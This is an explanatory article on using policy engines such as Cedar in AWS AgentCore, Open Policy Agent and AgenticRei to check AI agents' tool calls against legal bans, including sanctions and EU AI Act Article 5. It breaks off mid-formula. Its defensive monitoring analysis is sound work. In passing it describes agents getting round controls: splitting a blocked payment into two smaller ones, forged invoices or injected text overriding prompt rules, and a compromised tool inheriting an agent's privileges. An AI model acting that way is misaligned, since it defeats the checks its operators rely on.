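# Enforcing legal prohibitions on AI agents with policy engines: what can and cannot be checked at execution time

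## What a policy engine does when an AI agent tries to act

A policy engine is software that tests a proposed action against written rules and returns a verdict. Engineers first built policy engines to decide which employees or programs could open which files. Companies now also place them between AI agents and their tools, so that the engine can stop an action before it takes effect. Some of the rules are the company's own, and others stand in for legal prohibitions, such as a sanctions regulation that bans payments to a certain country.

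*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a series of actions, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as it goes. The model itself only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as send an email, query a database or pay a bill. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different steps, so nobody can approve the agent's behaviour in advance the way an auditor approves a fixed payment procedure. A company can, however, examine each call before the software carries it out.

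### One payment, from request to verdict

Consider a company whose agent pays suppliers. The agent has read an invoice and, to settle it, produces a call to a tool named pay_supplier. Two rules apply. The law (an invented one, simpler than any real sanctions regime) forbids payments to suppliers in a country with the code XX. The company itself lets the agent pay only sums below 50,000 euros. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools, the call looks like this:

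```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "invoice-4471",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Harbour Parts Ltd",
      "amount": 18400,
      "country": "XX"
    }
  }
}
```

The call first reaches the enforcement point, where the software holds it until the policy engine allows or denies it. In Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the enforcement point is a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway intercepts the traffic and evaluates each request before it allows or denies access to the tool. Until then, the bank has received nothing. The engine can check only traffic that passes through the gateway, so it would miss a payment the agent sent to the bank by another route. Even inside AgentCore,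 the engine evaluates only calls to MCP tools, and the gateway always lets through requests for stored prompts and resources, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*.

A component behind the enforcement point, called the policy decision point, decides whether to allow the request. In AgentCore, it bases the decision on the caller's identity (the principal), the operation (the action), the target (the resource) and the circumstances (the context). Here the principal is "payment-agent", the name in the agent's login token; the action is pay_supplier; the resource is the gateway; and the context holds the payee, the amount and the country. The policy decision point does not use the agent's reasoning or the invoice. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own prototype made a complete decision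 in less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary tests on a single machine.

Many rules depend on facts that the call does not contain, such as whether the payee is on a sanctions list or which country the company's supplier register places it in. Some engines can consult such sources directly; with others, a separate program has to fetch the facts. In AgentCore, a rule can use only the tool's input parameters and the caller's identity details, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. Rules in Cedar, the language that AgentCore uses, cannot read files or reach the network, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. This restriction makes the rules safe to run even when a stranger wrote them. It also means that the rule about country XX tests whatever the agent put in the country field, even if a forged invoice led the agent to write "NO". A company that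 wants to look up the payee elsewhere can do so in an interceptor, which is custom code that runs before the gateway calls the tool and, as AWS explains, can modify or refuse the request.

The rules are stored separately from the agent's code, so compliance staff can change them without changing the agent. If the policy engine allows a call, the gateway passes it to the tool and returns the result. If the engine denies the call, the agent receives an error message instead. The payment has not happened, but the agent is still running and may try something else. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead an agent to take paths nobody anticipated. For example, an agent blocked from paying 60,000 euros at once might pay 30,000 twice.

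### Default denial

A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names the principal, action and resource, and usually a condition. The company's two rules, slightly simplified, come out as follows:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "payment-agent" &&
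  context.input.amount < 50000
};

forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_supplier",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments"
) when {
  context.input.country == "XX"
};
```

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the engine combines them. If any forbid rule matches the request, the verdict is deny. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the verdict is allow. If nothing matches, the verdict is deny. Write P(r) for the set of permit rules that match a request r, and F(r) for the set of forbid rules that match it. Then

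allow(r) if and only if P(r) ≠ ∅ and F(r) = ∅.

The payment of 18,400 euros to country XX matches both rules, and the engine denies it. The engine allows the same payment to country NO. A payment of 60,000 euros to NO matches neither rule, and the engine denies it because no rule permits it.

That last case is default denial, which reverses the ordinary legal position. By law, a company may pay anyone it isn't forbidden to pay, but behind this engine the agent may make only the payments that some rule permits. A denial therefore doesn't establish that the act was illegal. It may mean only that nobody wrote a rule permitting it, which is the reason given in AWS's sample reply to a refused call.

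The company could leave out the forbid rule and write its permits so narrowly that they never cover country XX. But a colleague might later add a broader permit, say for urgent payments, that does cover it. An explicit forbid rule still applies after that change because no permit overrides it, which is reason enough to write one for a legal prohibition.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that developers use for many kinds of software besides AI agents. Its language, Rego, has no built-in forbid that beats every permit, so the author spells out both the default and the precedence:

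```
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "pay_supplier"
    input.amount < 50000
    not embargoed
}

embargoed if input.country in data.embargoed_countries
```

Here the list of countries is stored as separate data, so staff can update it without editing the rule. If the call arrives without a country field, however, the engine cannot establish that the country is embargoed. "Not embargoed" then holds, and the payment goes through even though the first line denies by default. The author has to handle missing facts separately, because default denial only covers missing rules.

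### An instruction, a permission and a verdict

Writing "never pay suppliers in country XX" into the agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model, is simpler than using a policy engine, but it can't block a payment call that the model makes anyway. Kaptein and colleagues grant that such an instruction makes a breach less likely. However, the model may ignore or misread it, and an attacker can override it with text hidden in material the agent reads, such as an invoice. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it gives no figure for how much a prompt helps. I doubt even a good figure would show that a prompt is enough, since the company is responsible for any prohibited payment that goes through, however rare.

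A fixed permission is less precise. If the company removes the agent's access to pay_supplier, the agent can't use it to make any payment, legal or illegal. This works well when the law prohibits a whole kind of action, but poorly when it forbids only some payments. AgentCore's tool list illustrates the difference. AWS explains that when an agent requests the list, there are no arguments to test yet, so the gateway shows every tool that the rules would permit in at least some circumstances. The payment agent therefore sees pay_supplier on its list, even though its call to make a payment to country XX still fails.

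A policy engine can allow one call and block another by the same agent to the same tool only if it decides on each action. Kaptein and colleagues want the engine to take the agent's earlier steps into account too, since reading a database may be harmless until the agent emails an outsider.

National cyber agencies recommend checks on each action as a security measure. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the American agencies CISA and NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates the guidance to 1 May 2026. One of its scenarios resembles the payment case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates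 its permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the actions are logged as those of a trusted agent.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation at runtime for each request. They also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers, and to get human approval before any high-impact action. These recommendations focus on whether the caller has authority, but a properly authorised agent can still make an illegal payment. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which probably rules out giving an agent access to the company's bank account.

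### Prohibitions, duties and the company's own rules

If a tool call would breach a legal prohibition, a policy engine can hold it. But when a company breaches a legal duty by failing to act, the engine has no call to deny. For example, the law might also require the company to report every attempted payment to country XX to an authority, and the company would breach that duty by not sending a report.

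Joshi and colleagues point out that neither Rego nor Cedar has a construct for duties. In their example, a compliance officer must log each access to a regulated dataset within 60 seconds. In either language, the policy author has to write a separate rule that checks whether the log entry exists and chain it to the other rules by hand. Their prototype, AgenticRei, attaches the duty to the permission. When the engine permits the access, a second component registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes.

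A Rego rule can return any structured value, including a reminder, so their description of Rego as a flat allow-or-deny language is a little unfair. But OPA does not track whether anyone acts on the reminder. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules that depend on earlier events in a session. A company can use it to forbid a second payment until the agent has reported the first, but the rule has no effect if the agent never attempts a second payment.

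The engine treats both the company's 50,000-euro limit and the embargo as conditions that a request meets or fails. But the finance director can raise the limit, while nobody in the company can waive the embargo. This difference matters when a system allows overrides. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a credential from the compliance department lets an agent export a regulated dataset despite an organisation-wide ban. That is sensible if the organisation made the ban itself. If the ban comes from law, the exception must also come from law, for instance as a licence from the competent authority. The company therefore needs a record of which rules are legal requirements and which are its own.

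### What companies can use in 2026

AWS made Policy in AgentCore generally available on 3 March 2026 in thirteen of its regions. According to AWS, customers can write rules in Cedar or in ordinary language, which the service converts to Cedar, and the rules apply whichever model drives the agent. Joshi and colleagues name OPA and Cedar as the external engines that industry uses. They also list Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a Cisco gateway and Wallarm's A2AS among the frameworks that enforce policy when an agent acts, through a deterministic layer independent of the model. A2AS fits that description poorly because, by their own account, it places policies mainly in the model's context and relies on the model to interpret them.

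Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they are in use and found that fifteen rest on commercial technology already in production. The ratings apply only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. This condition matters for legal prohibitions because the company that runs the payment agent also runs the engine, so its managers can delete the rule if they want the payment to country XX to go through.

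The largest claims are for the newest product, AWS's Greenlight. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on 1 December that AWS had opened a preview of the service, which applies automated reasoning (the use of mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements) to the rules that govern agents. AWS says that customers will need to test each rule only once. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes these rules as policies that companies set. Proving that an agent stays within such a rule does not prove that the rule matches its source. AWS's own introductory example for Cedar contains such a mismatch. The stated requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the engine denies a refund of exactly $500 even though it meets the requirement.

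## Turning a legal prohibition into a rule a machine can test

AWS's refund rule differed from its written requirement in only one case, a refund of exactly $500. A legal prohibition leaves more room for such mismatches because it usually combines several conditions, which lawyers call elements, and a tool call reveals only some of them. A person breaches the prohibition only if all its elements hold. To write a machine rule (the coded condition that represents the prohibition in the engine), the author has to choose the legal provision, list its elements and work out how software could establish each one.

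### From the provision to its elements

Real sanctions laws are long, but many contain a core sentence much like this invented one:

> A company must not knowingly make funds available, directly or indirectly, to a person on the sanctions list, unless the competent authority has licensed the payment.

A company that operates in several countries may have to obey several such laws, each with its own list. It then needs a separate rule for each, since a licence from one country's authority doesn't lift another country's ban. Once the author has settled on a provision, its elements come out like this:

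| Element | Wording | How the engine could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | a company | Lookup: company records show for whom the agent acts |
| Act | make funds available | Tool call, if the tool sends money; judgement, if the company forgives a debt or grants an unusual discount |
| Object | a person on the sanctions list | Lookup: the supplier register, screened against the list |
| Circumstances | directly or indirectly | Tool call and lookup for the direct payee; further lookup and often judgement for anyone behind the payee |
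| State of mind | knowingly | Judgement |
| Exception | a licence | Lookup for its payee, amount and expiry; judgement for conditions about purpose |

Write E₁ to Eₙ for the elements that must be present and X for the exception. An action a breaches the provision under this condition:

breach(a) = E₁(a) ∧ E₂(a) ∧ … ∧ Eₙ(a) ∧ ¬X(a)

The formula shows whether a mistake in the rule will cause false blocks or missed violations. If the author leaves out one of the E conditions or the exception, the rule still catches every breach but also blocks some lawful actions. If the author replaces an E condition with a narrower test, such as "the payee's name exactly matches a name on the list", the rule misses some breaches.

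"Knowingly" is therefore fairly safe to drop. The engine can't check what the company knows, and a rule without the word errs towards blocking lawful payments. It may block few of these in practice, because a company that pays after screening has matched the payee to the list will struggle to claim ignorance.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes writing down each control as a tuple, an ordered list with seven entries:

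κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the sanctions ban, a is the acting party (the payment agent), x is the kind of action (a payment), and r is the protected resource or outside effect (money leaving the company). φ is the condition (the payee is on the list and has no licence), and δ is the decision (deny). ε is the evidence the control leaves, and o is the person accountable for the control. These last two are worth including because the legal provision specifies neither, and a rule without an owner soon goes out of date. But the tuple has no separate entries for state of mind or exceptions, so both go into φ, where a reviewer can easily miss that the rule's author left one out.

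### The coded rule and what it leaves out

In Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, the rule could look like this:

```
package sanctions

default verdict := "undecided"

status := data.screening[input.payee_id]

licensed if {
    some licence in data.licences
    licence.payee_id == input.payee_id
    input.amount <= licence.max_amount
    time.now_ns() < licence.expires_ns
}

verdict := "deny" if {
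    status == "listed"
    not licensed
}

verdict := "allow" if status == "clear"

verdict := "allow" if {
    status == "listed"
    licensed
}
```

The engine consults this rule for every tool that sends money. A separate program first matches the payee to the company's supplier register and adds the register number as payee_id. Compliance staff screen suppliers in advance and mark each one in the register as "listed" or "clear". If a supplier hasn't been screened, or the number is missing, the verdict stays undecided. This closes the gap in the simpler embargo rule, which let a payment through when the country field was empty. An "allow" means only that this prohibition doesn't stop the payment, so the company's 50,000-euro limit still applies.

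Suppose a listed supplier has a licence for up to 20,000 euros. The rule allows a payment of 18,400 euros and denies one of 25,000. It also allows two payments of 18,400 euros, even if the authority meant 20,000 as a total, because it checks each payment separately.

Other omissions follow from the table of elements. The rule doesn't test whether a listed person owns the payee or will receive the money from it. It doesn't cover benefits that involve no payment tool, such as a cancelled debt. It doesn't check what an invoice is for, even if the licence covers only legal fees. It also relies on the screening, so a wrong match blocks an innocent supplier until someone corrects the register.

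The person writing the rule also has to attach the check to the right event. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that retrieves an outdated vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier the company hasn't approved. The company had a list of approved vendors, but the software did not check the order against it when the agent sent it. The sanctions rule would fail in the same way if the program looked up the payee when the agent read the invoice, but the agent then paid a different account.

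### Five bans in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain AI practices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. Most of these bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A policy engine running alongside a customer's agent can't stop a vendor from selling a banned system, so in practice it can check only use. The European Commission interprets "use" broadly in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), including both building the system into a larger process and misuse that the vendor never foresaw.

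The table marks the elements of five bans for an agent that can call the relevant tool. The marking follows from the wording of the Act and the guidelines, but the Commission doesn't sort the elements this way. The EU added the ban on intimate images in July 2026, with a later application date.

| Practice | Readable from the tool call | Obtainable by lookup | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
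| Harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | The message and its recipient | Earlier messages; what the recipient did next | Whether the technique is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive; whether it materially distorts behaviour; whether significant harm is reasonably likely |
| Intimate images without consent, Article 5(1)(ba) | The image tool, the prompt, any uploaded photograph | A record of the person's consent | Whether the image is realistic and the person identifiable; whether the consent was free and covers this image; the user's purpose |
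| Predicting crime from profiling, Article 5(1)(d) | A request for a risk score and the data sent with it | What other data the scoring tool uses | Whether the score rests solely on profiling or personality; whether it supports a human assessment that already has verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Untargeted scraping of faces, Article 5(1)(e) | The web address or camera, the number of files | Whether the images go into a facial recognition database | Whether the scraping is untargeted |
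| Emotion recognition at work, Article 5(1)(f) | The tool and the type of input | Whether the person is an employee or applicant; what the tool infers | Whether the use has a medical or safety reason |

Harmful manipulation is the prohibited practice least suited to a coded rule. According to the European Commission, four conditions must all be met: someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system; the system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour; and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. A policy engine can hold a message before it is sent, but the distortion and the harm happen afterwards, outside the system. Proving that the company meant well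 would not help either, because a distorting effect meets the third condition even without intent.

The company could test something simpler, such as whether each message discloses that it comes from an AI system. The Commission considers visible labels a way to reduce the risk of deception, but says a labelled chatbot or deepfake may still distort behaviour enough to fall under the ban. A rule about labels therefore enforces a useful precaution but doesn't test whether the system violates the ban.

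The ban on emotion recognition at work is easier to turn into a testable rule. It covers only systems that use biometric data, according to the law firm Freshfields, and biometric data includes typing patterns as well as facial expressions. The ban therefore applies to inferring anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but not from the words of their email. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Both voices are on the same recording, so the rule must check which speaker the tool will analyse, as well as which tool and file are being used. The rule must also cover applicants, since the ban applies from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

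Applying the exception for medical or safety reasons takes judgement, but not on every call. A lawyer can assess a particular use once, such as a system that monitors crane drivers for panic, and record the approval with its scope and expiry date. The engine then only has to look up the approval, as it does with a sanctions licence. This works when the same use recurs in much the same form, so it works badly for manipulation, where each message and recipient may differ.

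The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission calls its examples indicative and requires a case-by-case assessment. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats that requirement.

### Open texture

Words such as "untargeted" and "significant" have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture: they clearly apply to some cases and clearly don't apply to others, but their meaning doesn't settle the cases in between. Hart's example, from an article of 1958 and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car counts. Hart thought that somebody has to decide the unclear cases with the rule's purpose in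 mind, and that better drafting can't remove this need because no legislator foresees every combination of facts.

Suppose a programmer codes the park's ban on vehicles for an automatic gate as "deny entry to anything with wheels and a motor". The gate would wrongly keep out an electric wheelchair and an ambulance on its way to an injured jogger, and wrongly admit a horse-drawn cart. The programmer can add an exception for ambulances and a clause about horses, but each patch covers only a case someone has thought of. Hart's critic Lon Fuller asked about a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck has wheels and a motor, but measuring it further won't show whether the ban was meant to cover it.

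A park keeper would at least notice that the truck is an odd case. The gate returns "deny" for both the truck and a delivery van, and its log doesn't show that the truck was harder to judge. A better design codes only the clear cases. The engine denies cars, allows pushchairs and returns "undecided" for the rest, which can then go to a person or, as some companies prefer, to a language model.

Coding a legal prohibition too broadly can block lawful actions, so it isn't always the cautious choice. In an example from Koch and Wellbrock, a coarse rule blocks every vendor outside the company's catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency and could have approved as an exception. With a legal prohibition, the consequences can be worse than delay, because a company that withholds a lawful payment may be breaking its contract with the supplier.

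### Mistakes in coding clear wording

Precise wording doesn't guarantee a correct rule. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) gave GPT-4 four short norms in English to translate into code. Three of the translations ran without error but encoded the wrong norm.

One norm required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would treat a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero kilometres away. Another norm required people to leave the room if they wore no tie or were blond. The code required everybody to leave, which was also the expected result in three of the model's four tests. A third norm required a secretary to write down whatever a manager was obliged to do, but the code never checked whether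 the person was a manager. The model had written the correct expected result in a comment beside the test that contradicted it.

Wiles had accepted all three translations as correct and found these mistakes only while preparing the paper. The experiment was a single session with a model from January 2024, without repeated trials and with Wiles as the only judge, so it gives no error rate for current models. It does show how a motivated reviewer can miss mistakes in a plausible rule, which suggests that the rule's author should test it with cases that differ in one element at a time. For the sanctions rule, these would be a listed payee without a licence (deny), the same payee with a valid licence (allow), the same payee with an expired licence (deny), a payee marked clear (allow) and a payee nobody has screened (undecided). A lawyer should write the expected verdicts before anyone runs the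 code.

Sometimes a provision has two readings. Wiles cites *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, a 2017 US appeal that depended on a missing comma in Maine's overtime statute. Anyone who coded the statute before the ruling would have had to pick one reading, probably without noticing the other.

Wiles also recommends separating definitions from the duties and bans that use them. In the Rego rule above, the status line defines who counts as listed, and the deny rule applies the ban to them. If the law changes who counts, staff can update the screening without changing the ban.

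### Choosing which prohibitions to check at execution time

Not every prohibition is worth coding. Koch offers a rubric with six criteria for deciding whether a requirement suits a check at execution time:

| Criterion | Favours a check at execution time | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The company must prevent the harm before the action runs | People can mostly assess the harm only afterwards |
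| Observability before the action | Software can observe the state and context it needs | Critical context is missing or emerges later |
| Determinacy of the rule | The author can write a crisp rule | The policy needs open-ended interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement load | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Human or contextual judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can audit or correct the action later |
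| Clarity of evidence | Logs can record the outcome and who caused it | The evidence is ambiguous or hard to attribute |

Scoring is the third of Koch's five steps, after extracting the objective and writing the tuple. The fourth is to assign the control to a layer, such as system design, the check at execution time or a later audit, and the fifth is to name the evidence and the owner. Koch applies these steps to a purchasing agent. A ban on orders to unapproved vendors and a requirement of human approval for purchases above 5,000 euros both score high. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly scores low, and Koch assigns it to system design, audits and human review.

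Koch and Wellbrock reduce the decision to four yes-or-no questions, which they call the ODTA test. Can the engine observe the event before or at the moment of action (observability)? Is the rule crisp enough to automate without unacceptable ambiguity (decidability)? Can the engine intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task (timeliness)? And can someone later reconstruct the evidence from logs or signatures, even if enforcement was imperfect (attestability)? With O, D, T and A for the answers, they place a requirement r like this:

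O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r) ⇒ check at execution time

A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)) ⇒ rely first on later audit

Koch and Wellbrock also describe two classes that the formulas don't capture. If the key facts are neither observable nor recoverable, the company has to deal with the requirement when it designs the system. If people dispute what the rule means, a human should decide. The classes can overlap. A vague rule with excellent logs satisfies the formula for audit, but under the verbal description it needs human judgement. They assign fair ranking to both classes.

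The ban on paying a listed supplier directly easily passes both the observability and decidability tests. The ban on paying one indirectly usually fails on observability. The ban on harmful manipulation fails on decidability, and often on observability too, because the effect on the recipient comes later. The ban on emotion recognition at work can pass both tests once the company has recorded which uses fall under the exception.

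The tests are useful checklists, but little evidence supports them. Koch is an author of both papers, which use the same purchasing agent as their worked example. Koch leaves empirical validation to future work, and Koch and Wellbrock say research is still needed on whether different people applying ODTA reach the same answer. The six criteria have no weights, so someone who finds four in favour and two against has no guidance on how to decide.

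Neither test was designed for legal prohibitions, and this matters most for reversibility. Koch argues for leaving a matter to audit if it can be corrected later. That is sensible for a company's own spending rules, but a payment to a sanctioned person may be a breach as soon as the money is available to them, even if the bank recovers it the next day. A legal prohibition also still applies despite a low score. If the engine can't test for manipulation, the company still has to avoid it, perhaps by letting the agent send only messages that a person has drafted.

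### Exceptions, conflicts and duties in AgenticRei

The sanctions rule expresses its exception with the words "not licensed". Joshi and colleagues argue that governing agents requires a richer language, and their prototype, AgenticRei, uses one called Rei. Rei can express permissions, prohibitions, obligations (duties to act) and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Its RulePriority statement specifies which of two rules prevails.

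Their payments example combines all of these. A prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments on its own. A permission lets it pay if it presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy, and a RulePriority statement ranks this permission above the prohibition. The permission carries an obligation to file a Currency Transaction Report with FinCEN, the American financial-crime authority, within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report if the other party is legally exempt, and a second RulePriority statement ranks the dispensation above the obligation. When the engine allows the payment, the software adds the text of the obligation to the tool's result so that the agent can act on it.

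The example is illustrative, and its code also contains mismatches that a more expressive language didn't prevent. Joshi and colleagues say the report is required for payments above the reporting threshold, but the code requires it for every payment with treasury approval, whatever the amount. American law requires this report for large transactions in physical cash, which an agent that sends electronic payments doesn't handle. The policy also contains no other permission and denies by default, so on its own it would block a ten-dollar payment that lacked treasury approval.

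Joshi and colleagues claim that existing engines mostly can't express such policies. For exceptions, the claim is too strong. They call their export example, in which a compliance credential lifts the organisation's ban, inexpressible in engines with flat lists of rules. Cedar can produce the same verdicts if the enforcement point verifies the credential first:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"export", resource);

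forbid(principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated }
unless {
  context has credentialIssuer &&
  context.credentialIssuer == "acme-compliance"
};
```

Cedar does not let an author declare, in a separate named statement, that one rule outranks another. Its forbid rules always win, so the author has to write the exception into the prohibition. With RulePriority, an auditor can see who ranked the two rules and when, and a higher authority can control that ranking. This helps a company with hundreds of rules from several departments, but it affects how easily the rules can be maintained more than which actions the engine can block.

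The paper's abstract contradicts its later discussion of duties. The abstract groups XACML, an older access-control standard from the OASIS consortium, with Rego and Cedar as systems that only permit or prohibit. But XACML has an obligation element, which lets a policy attach a duty to its verdict for the enforcement point to carry out. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this in their related work section, along with XACML's combining algorithms, which settle conflicts by fixed methods such as letting any denial prevail. They still object that XACML doesn't track an obligation through to its deadline and fulfilment. That is fair, but AgenticRei does this tracking in a component outside the policy engine, and a developer could build a similar one for XACML or Rego.

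Rei also lets a policy author write one ban for a whole class. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results as soon as someone declares them a subclass. Joshi and colleagues say that a Rego or Cedar author must list every type or maintain a separate list. But Cedar's "in" operator tests membership through nested groups, so one rule can cover everything placed under a health-information group. Unlike Cedar's groups, Rei's logic can infer memberships that nobody entered directly. In both systems, the ban doesn't cover a new kind of record until someone supplies the facts that place it in the class.

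## Checking single actions and sequences of actions

Some breaches consist of steps that would each be lawful alone, like the two payments that together exceeded the sanctions licence. A policy engine can catch such a breach only if it records, in order, what the agent has done and received so far in the task, and tests each new tool call against that history.

### An information barrier in a bank

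A large bank has an advisory side, which helps companies buy other companies, and a trading side, which deals in shares. The advisers learn of takeovers before the public does. Insider-dealing law forbids people to trade on such knowledge or pass it on improperly, so banks put an information barrier between the two sides.

Suppose the advisers have an agent with two tools. It uses read_file to open documents on pending deals, and it can use send_message to write to anyone in the bank, including the traders, whom it asks for market prices every morning. One day it opens the file on a secret takeover and then asks the traders how easily somebody could buy a large block of the target's shares. A rule for read_file has to allow the first call because reading deal files is the agent's job, and a rule for send_message has to allow the second because the same question is harmless from an agent that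 never opened the file. Searching the message for confidential text wouldn't help, since the question contains none.

Kaptein and colleagues describe a harder version with two agents. An advisory agent reads deal data and delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's answer then gives the advisory agent information from the other side of the barrier. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and the engine can detect the breach only from a record that covers both agents.

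*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 rules that 64 software projects had written for their coding agents. Software could test 29% of the rules against a single operating system event. Rules that spanned several events, because they depended on the order of events or the path of data, made up 16%, and 81% of the projects had at least one. These are working rules, such as running the tests before saving a change, so the share of multi-event rules among legal prohibitions may be quite different.

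### The policy function

Kaptein and colleagues define a rule as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, plus whatever the company has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P is the history, a list of steps, each with a type, an input and an output. The proposed action s\* has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the shared state, in which the engine records facts about all the company's agents, such as which agents have opened files on each side of a barrier. The function returns the probability that the action would break the rule. For the information barrier, it returns 1 if s\* involves one side and Σ records that the agent has had data from the other.

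An ordinary permission fits the same scheme, but checking it uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Kaptein and colleagues require that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Otherwise, an auditor who reran the check on the logged inputs might get a different verdict from the engine's.

Several rules usually apply to one action. With πⱼ for the result of rule j, the engine combines them like this:

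v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

If every rule returns 0 or 1, a single 1 makes v equal to 1, so any rule can stop the action on its own, as a forbid rule can in Cedar. Values in between are harder to interpret. Results of 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, which Kaptein and colleagues read as the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. That reading is correct only if the two risks are independent. If two rules react to the same fact and each returns 0.5, v is 0.75, although the true probability may still be 0.5. Kaptein and colleagues also claim that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of rules, but they acknowledge as an open problem that many low scores together can block an action that no single rule would block. For example, ten rules that each return 0.1 give a score of 0.65.

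Most of the paper's example rules are yes-or-no tests and avoid this difficulty. One graded example, a rule to stop data leaving the company, divides the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has touched by the top of the scale. An agent that has read level-three data on a four-level scale scores 0.75 for any message to an outsider. This number measures how serious a leak would be, and nobody has checked whether three in four such messages break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the reference implementation, by the company Kyvvu, uses uncalibrated scores like this. They treat the choice of which scores should lead to a block separately and tie it to a budget for expected violations.

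A history can run to thousands of steps, and rereading it before every call would be slow. The engine therefore keeps a compact state m and updates it after each step s:

mᵢ₊₁ = update(mᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The rules then read m instead of P. A barrier for one agent needs a single entry in m, which records whether the agent has opened a deal file. Other examples in the paper need the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a human has approved the action, and the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues say the replacement is exact for all their example rules, meaning it never changes a verdict. But m holds only the facts someone chose to keep, so if compliance staff add a rule halfway through a task that depends on another fact, the engine has to rebuild that fact from the full log or do without it.

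*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the history with a fixed set of records. Software computes some of these records directly, such as whether a required approval is still outstanding. A language model fills in others, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. The verdict follows mechanically from the records, so an error in them leads to a wrong verdict.

In Kyvvu's implementation, updates to the shared state reach all agents after a short delay. Kaptein and colleagues consider this sufficient for information barriers in normal operation, though the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. A bank that wants a strict barrier would have to make each check wait until the engine has recorded every earlier step, which would slow the agents. The paper reports no experiment, so how often the delay matters is unknown.

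### Rules a monitor can enforce by watching

Computer scientists studied this kind of enforcement long before AI agents existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a system's steps and halting the system when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances.

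Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can put matters right. Write R for the set of executions that obey the rule, σ for an execution, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Then

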